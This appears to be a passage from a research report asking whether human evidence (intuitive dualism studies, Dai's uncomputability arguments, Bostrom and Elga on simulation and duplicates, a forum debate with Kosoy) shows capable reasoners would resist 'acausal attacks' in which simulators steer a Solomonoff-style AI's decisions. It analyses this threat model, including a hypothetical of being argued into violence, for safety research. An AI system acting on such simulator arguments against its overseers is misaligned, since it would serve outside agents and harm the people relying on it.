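The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that children are intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as distinct from the body. According to Cognition and Culture's *We are not intuitive monists*, he argues that people use one kind of inference to explain why a ball rolls and another to explain why a person acts, so they find it easy to imagine a dead person's thoughts continuing without a body. Young children know that they need a brain to do sums, but they don't think it is responsible for loving a sister or pretending to be a kangaroo. In one experiment, children who heard about a mouse eaten by an alligator were more likely to think the mouse was still afraid than still hungry.

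Bruce Hood and colleagues told five- and six-year-olds that a live hamster had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. The children then gave it new memories by showing it a picture, whispering their names to it and tickling it. Next, a machine appeared to copy the hamster, though a hidden experimenter supplied the second one. The children thought the copy was more likely to share the original's physical traits than its memories.

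In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) turned this into a thought experiment for adults. Participants read about a device that scans every atom of an object and builds an identical copy. They learnt six physical facts about a hamster called Jimmy, such as his limp, and six mental ones, such as his fear of a cruel lab intern. They then rated how far each fact applied to Jimmy and to his copy, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), with 4 meaning undecided. Later versions left out the hamsters' names or replaced the hamster with a human scientist or a robot. The table gives the average ratings for the copy.

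| What the device copied | Participants | Physical traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hamster | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Unnamed hamster | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 (computational traits) |

Some participants may have doubted that the device worked, so Forstmann and Burgmer looked separately at the 29 people who gave the named hamster and its copy identical physical ratings. These people still rated the copy's mental traits 1.15 points lower than the original's. The robot results also suggest that people weren't just rating every copy's abilities lower.

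Two further experiments tested whether dualism is a default that people correct with effort. In one, 73 people did the task while remembering either "1234567" or a jumble of seven characters. The gap between the copy's physical and mental ratings was 0.90 points with the easy string and 1.77 with the hard one, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the other, German students first wrote about a time when either careful reasoning or intuition had served them well. The gap was 1.99 points for those who wrote about reasoning and 3.46 for those who wrote about intuition.

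These ratings are weaker evidence of dualism than the paper's title suggests. Participants on the whole did not deny that the copy had the original's mind. The copy's average mental rating was close to "undecided" for the named hamster and above it for the unnamed hamster and the human scientist. One mental trait was that Jimmy vividly remembers his sister. A physicalist might reasonably doubt that a hamster made one second ago can remember a sister it has never met, even if its brain is in the same state as Jimmy's. The effect also shrank when the device rebuilt an animal from its original molecules. Forstmann and Burgmer take this to show that people believe in a hidden essence of the mind, but some participants may also have been thinking about whether the copy was the same individual.

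Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, measured how quickly people sorted words into paired categories, instead of asking them about copies. Across five experiments, people responded faster to "body" when it was paired with physical properties such as "solid", but such pairings did not speed up responses to "mind". In the last three experiments, people responded faster to "mind" when it was paired with "airy". The bias appeared even in participants who explicitly rejected dualism. These results concern associations between words, and a person could associate minds with air, as people associate anger with heat, without expecting a mind to survive its brain.

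*The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* reports that people think a person's knowledge is among the traits most likely to persist in the afterlife, but among the least likely to carry over to a replica of the person's body. Both answers make sense if the mind is separate from the body, survives death, and cannot be copied by a machine.

### Evidence that they are not

In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested whether most people give dualist answers about death, as they should if dualism were the human default. In all six populations studied, which included non-Western societies with diverse beliefs, most responses from most participants were not dualist. Participants did show the familiar pattern of judging psychological traits more likely than bodily ones to continue after death. But a person can contribute to that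 pattern without being much of a dualist, by thinking that nearly everything ends at death and being slightly less sure that knowledge ends than that hunger does.

*Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods* (Barlev and Shtulman, 2021) argues more generally that people are not inherent dualists. Many scholars explain the popularity of gods, ghosts and souls by saying that people naturally think of minds as separable from bodies. Barlev and Shtulman argue that people can learn to think this way, but only with cultural teaching and a suitable context. On this view, disembodied minds are popular partly because they are counterintuitive, which makes stories about them memorable.

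An experiment with Christians supports the view that people don't naturally think of minds without bodies. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) asked believers to judge whether statements about God, the Holy Spirit and Jesus were true or false. Participants were slower and less accurate when doctrine conflicted with ordinary expectations about a person's body, such as the expectation that a person can be in only one place at a time. These statements should have been easy to judge if participants naturally thought of minds without bodies.

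Religious belief does not fit Cartesian dualism well. Hodge (2008) argues in *Descartes' Mistake* that beliefs about the afterlife count against the idea that people are intuitive Cartesians. Christianity and Islam, for example, teach that the dead will have a bodily existence. Forstmann and Burgmer (2018) also conclude in *A free will needs a free mind* that ordinary beliefs about mind and body are more complex than earlier research suggested.

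The two sides' results are compatible if people have several ways of thinking about minds and use different ones for different tasks. People may reason as dualists about a copying machine or an afterlife, but apply their expectations about bodies when they think about what a god can do. This makes it doubtful that people start with a single theory they later have to overcome.

### What this says about discovery

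If humans are dualists by default, many have learnt to correct this error, which gives some support to the claim that a capable reasoner could discover physicalism. If not, people may never have had this error to correct, so their present views don't show whether a reasoner that began with it would abandon it.

None of these experiments tests whether people are Cartesian reasoners in the relevant sense. Children who think a dead mouse is still afraid also believe the alligator is a real animal, not a pattern in their own observations. They see themselves as one of the world's many inhabitants. AIXI has no such hypothesis about itself, and nobody has found a stage of childhood at which people lack one.

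The opinions of philosophers have a similar limitation. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and about 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. The figures in their 2009 survey were about 56 and 27 per cent, but the two surveys covered different groups, so the difference need not mean that anyone changed their mind. After centuries of argument, experts who know the same science still disagree about the nature of the mind. This counts against the idea that able reasoners quickly converge on a metaphysical theory. But it is weak evidence about how they form hypotheses, because a philosopher can deny that experience is physical and still reason as a physicalist.

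History may be better evidence than surveys. Kosoy and Appel remark that people took centuries to stop treating minds as metaphysically privileged. In the discussion under Xu's post, Kosoy speculated that people might be Cartesian reasoners who learnt physicalism by coming to trust a hypothesis that reasons as a physicalist. Using such a hypothesis is inefficient, so people would keep it for subjects that need it, such as the laws of physics, and use more direct models for everything else. That inefficiency might explain why science started so late, and why people tried to keep believing that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and resisted the theory of evolution and materialist theories of the mind.

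Kosoy said this idea had not yet "crystallized" in her mind, and the history has other explanations. People accepted that the Earth moves only after they had better measurements and telescopes, and they may have resisted evolution because it threatened their religion. A reasoner with no such loyalties and access to existing knowledge might make the same discoveries very quickly. If Kosoy is right, though, the human case supports the claim that a reasoner would reach physicalist beliefs but counts against the claim that it would do so in time to resist an attack. Attackers may need to influence only one decision, and people made many important ones before they had modern physics.

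The studies of adults also suggest that learning a theory doesn't remove the old way of thinking. Forstmann and Burgmer note that most Western adults, when asked directly, deny that mind and body are entirely independent. If they are right that dualism is the default, the same adults return to it when they are distracted or thinking quickly. Such a person has discovered physicalism but only partly adopted it, and an attack could rely on the dualism that remains.

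### Believing in something no program can compute

Wei Dai has argued that people can come to believe that their prior was wrong, which a Solomonoff reasoner can't do. In a story from *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell us boxes that work as halting oracles, answering one question an hour about whether a given program will ever stop. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can, and its answers are always right. Many people are ready to believe the aliens. But the machine that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, which gives no weight to any universe that no program can compute, so it concludes that the box has been right every time by chance.

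A machine with a stronger prior would have the same problem with a more powerful box. If its hypotheses were programs with access to a halting oracle, it could believe in the aliens' box but not in one that solved the halting problem for those programs. Dai had once suggested measuring simplicity by the shortest definition in set theory instead of the shortest program. He found that this would also rule out a device that could decide the truth of any statement in set theory, which people would consider very unlikely but not impossible.

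Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, generalised the argument. For any prior P that somebody has defined, one can describe an object as the first on some ordered list to which P gives a probability below a certain extremely small number. That description is short, so a truly universal prior should give the object more weight than P does. P is therefore not universal. This resembles Putnam's argument that, for any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that defeats it.

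Yudkowsky replied that using the Solomonoff prior requires only that reasoning about the universe be computable, not the universe itself. If a computer could carry out a person's thinking, even about uncomputable things, then the Solomonoff mixture already includes a program that makes the same predictions. Dominance limits how far the mixture's total surprise can exceed that program's. Dai accepted that a computable human couldn't beat the Solomonoff prior in a prediction game.

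*Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* gives a variant of the story in which the aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand digits of Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits look random to every program. People verify a few digits and become more confident in the rest. The Solomonoff reasoner can do the same once it has read the sheet, because a short program can predict that each newly calculated digit will match the one on the paper, and every match raises that program's weight. The claim that the reasoner would keep giving each new digit a probability of one half seems true only if it hasn't read the sheet. Similarly, the reasoner could learn to rely on the black box's answers without any hypothesis in which the box does something that no computer can.

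Dai then looked for cases in which a person would still do better. He first imagined a being that could compute the Solomonoff predictor's guesses and always chose the opposite symbol. Guessing 0 every time would beat the predictor by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky answered that counting correct guesses was the wrong measure. The predictor's probabilities would probably approach one half, so its total surprise would be only finitely greater than that of somebody who treated the sequence as coin tosses.

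Dai's next example was a betting game without an adversary. It uses busy beaver numbers, where BB(n) is the largest number that a program of size n can print before stopping. BB(n) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The players see BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s followed by a 0, and so on with BB(4), BB(8) and later terms. Betting on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is a 0, while betting on 1 always pays 2^(−100). A person who understands the sequence can prove that always betting on 1 is better, because the runs of 1s soon become so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than 1.

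A Solomonoff reasoner expects the run to end at places with short descriptions, such as the point where it is exactly twice as long as the previous run. If the description takes fewer than 100 bits, the reasoner gives a 0 there a probability above 2^(−100), so it bets on 0. Dai argues that it will keep making this mistake and fall behind without limit. A computer could easily follow the person's betting strategy, although the beliefs that justify it are not computable.

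So the reply works for prediction but not necessarily for decisions. A program in the mixture can imitate a person's predictions, but the reasoner still chooses its bets using its own combined probabilities. Likewise, in an acausal attack, a program that reasons like a sensible person and dismisses the simulators would protect the reasoner no more than a physicalist program among its hypotheses does.

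Dai's argument shows that people are not Solomonoff reasoners, but it leaves open how they can revise their assumptions and whether the same ability would take them from Cartesian beliefs to physicalist ones.

### People who accept simulation arguments

Nick Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) gives an argument that people can consider without any special prior. Suppose that a fraction f of civilisations at our stage survive to acquire enormous computing power, and that each of these runs, on average, N detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. If simulated and real histories contain the same number of people on average, the proportion of all such people who are simulated is

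fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in 1,000 survives and each survivor runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and about 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors run many of them, or we are almost certainly in one. The step from the proportion of simulated people to our own case assumes that someone who can't tell whether she is simulated should match her confidence to that proportion. A physicalist who thinks the number of copies is irrelevant could reject that step.

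Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which means assigning a probability of about one third to being simulated. He also thought this should change people's behaviour very little. We know almost nothing about what simulators would want, so ordinary study of the world remains our best guide to how they have arranged it. Someone can therefore take the simulation hypothesis seriously without being open to manipulation by simulators. Acausal attack also requires the victim to work out what the simulators want, and people have so far had no reliable way to do that.

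Adam Elga supplied that step by having the simulators state their wishes. In "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004), Dr. Evil is safe in a fortress on the Moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his fortress, with the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders, he will live comfortably, and if he doesn't, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that if Dr. Evil believes the message, as he does in the story, he should assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate and should surrender.

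Elga supports the figure of one half with another case. Experimenters duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learnt nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. Suppose instead that the experimenters wake both men whatever the coin does, and let a be the probability that each gives to being Al. If one of them learnt that either "heads, and I am Al" or "tails, and I am the duplicate" was true, he would be in the same position as the man who wakes in the first version. The odds between those two possibilities, 0.1a to 0.9(1 − a), must therefore be 1 to 9, which is true only if a is one half.

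The Force has to send a message, so this is not strictly an acausal attack. But it achieves what the attackers want without depending on any Cartesian fault, since Dr. Evil has ordinary human beliefs about physics and the duplicate really exists. He is vulnerable because he cares about his own comfort, so he can't answer that the real Dr. Evil has more at stake. Better reasoning might make him more likely to give in, since a less thoughtful villain would ignore the message.

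Elga was somewhat uneasy about this conclusion. If it is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his fortress with brains in vats that shared his experiences and would suffer if they surrendered. The Force could respond with more brains of its own, and the side with the most would win. Some readers may take this as a reason to reject equal division among duplicates. Nobody has tried such a threat on a real person, so the example shows what that principle recommends, not what people would do.

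### Would a person believe the attackers?

In the discussion under Xu's post, the commenter who had proposed an aversion to anthropic reasoning asked Kosoy whether she would come to believe the attackers' story if she spent much time on metacosmology, which he presumed she hadn't. If she would, he argued, she was in a sense on their side. If she wouldn't, it seemed to follow that a smart general reasoner wouldn't either, because she is one. He also asked why a machine couldn't invent a theory that resists the attack, as she had, or simply read hers. If the machine couldn't change its prior, he suggested, it might still be safe with a prior like hers.

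Even if Kosoy would resist, that would show only that at least one capable reasoner does. Answering yes to this report's question requires the much stronger claim that every capable reasoner resists. The commenter's last suggestion is easier to defend because it concerns only reasoners that start with a human-like prior.

Kosoy answered that the attack depends on one's position, as it does for the Holy One and the milkmaid in her allegory. People who advise a powerful reasoner are in the milkmaid's position, so even if they studied metacosmology and rejected the attackers' story, that would be poor evidence of what they would believe in the reasoner's place.

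The two also disagreed about whether such a belief would move anyone to act. The commenter thought it would not, because people acquire their goals from examples. Someone in the Holy One's place would come to want to help El'Azar, help her summoner and repair the cosmos, without distinguishing these aims. If she later decided that El'Azar had not summoned her, she would feel torn, but would usually choose the vivid person in front of her. The commenter was fairly sure that no argument from metacosmology could make him stab his family.

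Kosoy asked the commenter to suppose he was highly confident that simulators would send his whole family to hell if he didn't stab them, and would revive them in heaven if he did. Kosoy pointed out that people already cut others open in surgery and inject them with material from germs for their own good, and that some have done terrible things because they believed gods would reward or punish them. The commenter replied that he couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument, because he would always doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. He also suspected that people who act strangely for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as hearing a voice or wanting to fit in.

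His doubt does protect people, and probably explains why those who have studied the attack closely show no sign of working for the simulators. But it may protect them only because they reason so badly about other universes. Kosoy's third condition for the attack is enough reasoning power to do metacosmology, which nobody has yet. The religious examples also count somewhat against the commenter. Whatever their motives, people have organised their lives around the supposed wishes of beings they never met, on much weaker arguments than a successful metacosmology would provide.

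### From people to other reasoners

Billions of people provide only about one independent example for an inference about all capable reasoners. They inherited their brains from the same ancestors, so whatever makes them resistant to abstract arguments, or able to question their assumptions, probably has a common cause.

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) asks what we can learn from that example. People began with no concept of probability, developed expected value, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then came to suspect that even these were wrong or incomplete. It is not obvious why foragers would have evolved this ability. Dai suggests that almost all possible minds may have it, with agents that have a fixed prior as a rare exception. The ability may instead be a side effect of selection for something else, or luck. He does not know how to tell which explanation is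 correct. Human success would be a good guide to other reasoners only if the first one holds.

Differences between people suggest that their views about the mind depend on more than general intelligence. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) describes a study in which Iris Berent and Rachel Theodore found that autistic people are more likely than others to see body and mind as one. This fits the theory that dualism comes from the ability to infer what other people are thinking. If so, humans make this error for a different reason than AIXI, whose error comes from the format of its hypotheses. A reasoner could lack the human bias and still be Cartesian, and it might need a different discovery to correct itself.

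People also correct one another. Forstmann and Burgmer cite research suggesting that children acquire physicalism through education and their culture, so hardly anyone works it out alone. If a woman announced that simulators had chosen her, she would soon hear objections from friends, who would have no reason to think themselves chosen. She can also see that other people's thinking depends on their brains and conclude that hers does too. A solitary reasoner unlike anyone else has neither advantage. But a community can also reinforce a mistake, as religious movements sometimes have, so the effect of other people depends on who they are and whether their errors are independent.

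Another difficulty is that nobody knows what prior people start with. The commenter doubted that human genes specify one kind of bridge rule over another. He thought that if people have bridge rules at all, the rules emerge from a complicated interaction between experience and several learning processes, and that the same might be true of a machine. Kosoy replied that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so programmers control what the machine can believe. Even if the commenter is right about people, this doesn't show that they overcame a Cartesian prior, because they may have begun with a mixture of habits that never favoured simulators.

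Finally, people may never have been worth attacking, since they don't make decisions with the Solomonoff prior. If nobody has attacked them, their ordinary lives don't show that they could resist. People might also be under attack already and not find out until they face the decision the attackers want to influence.
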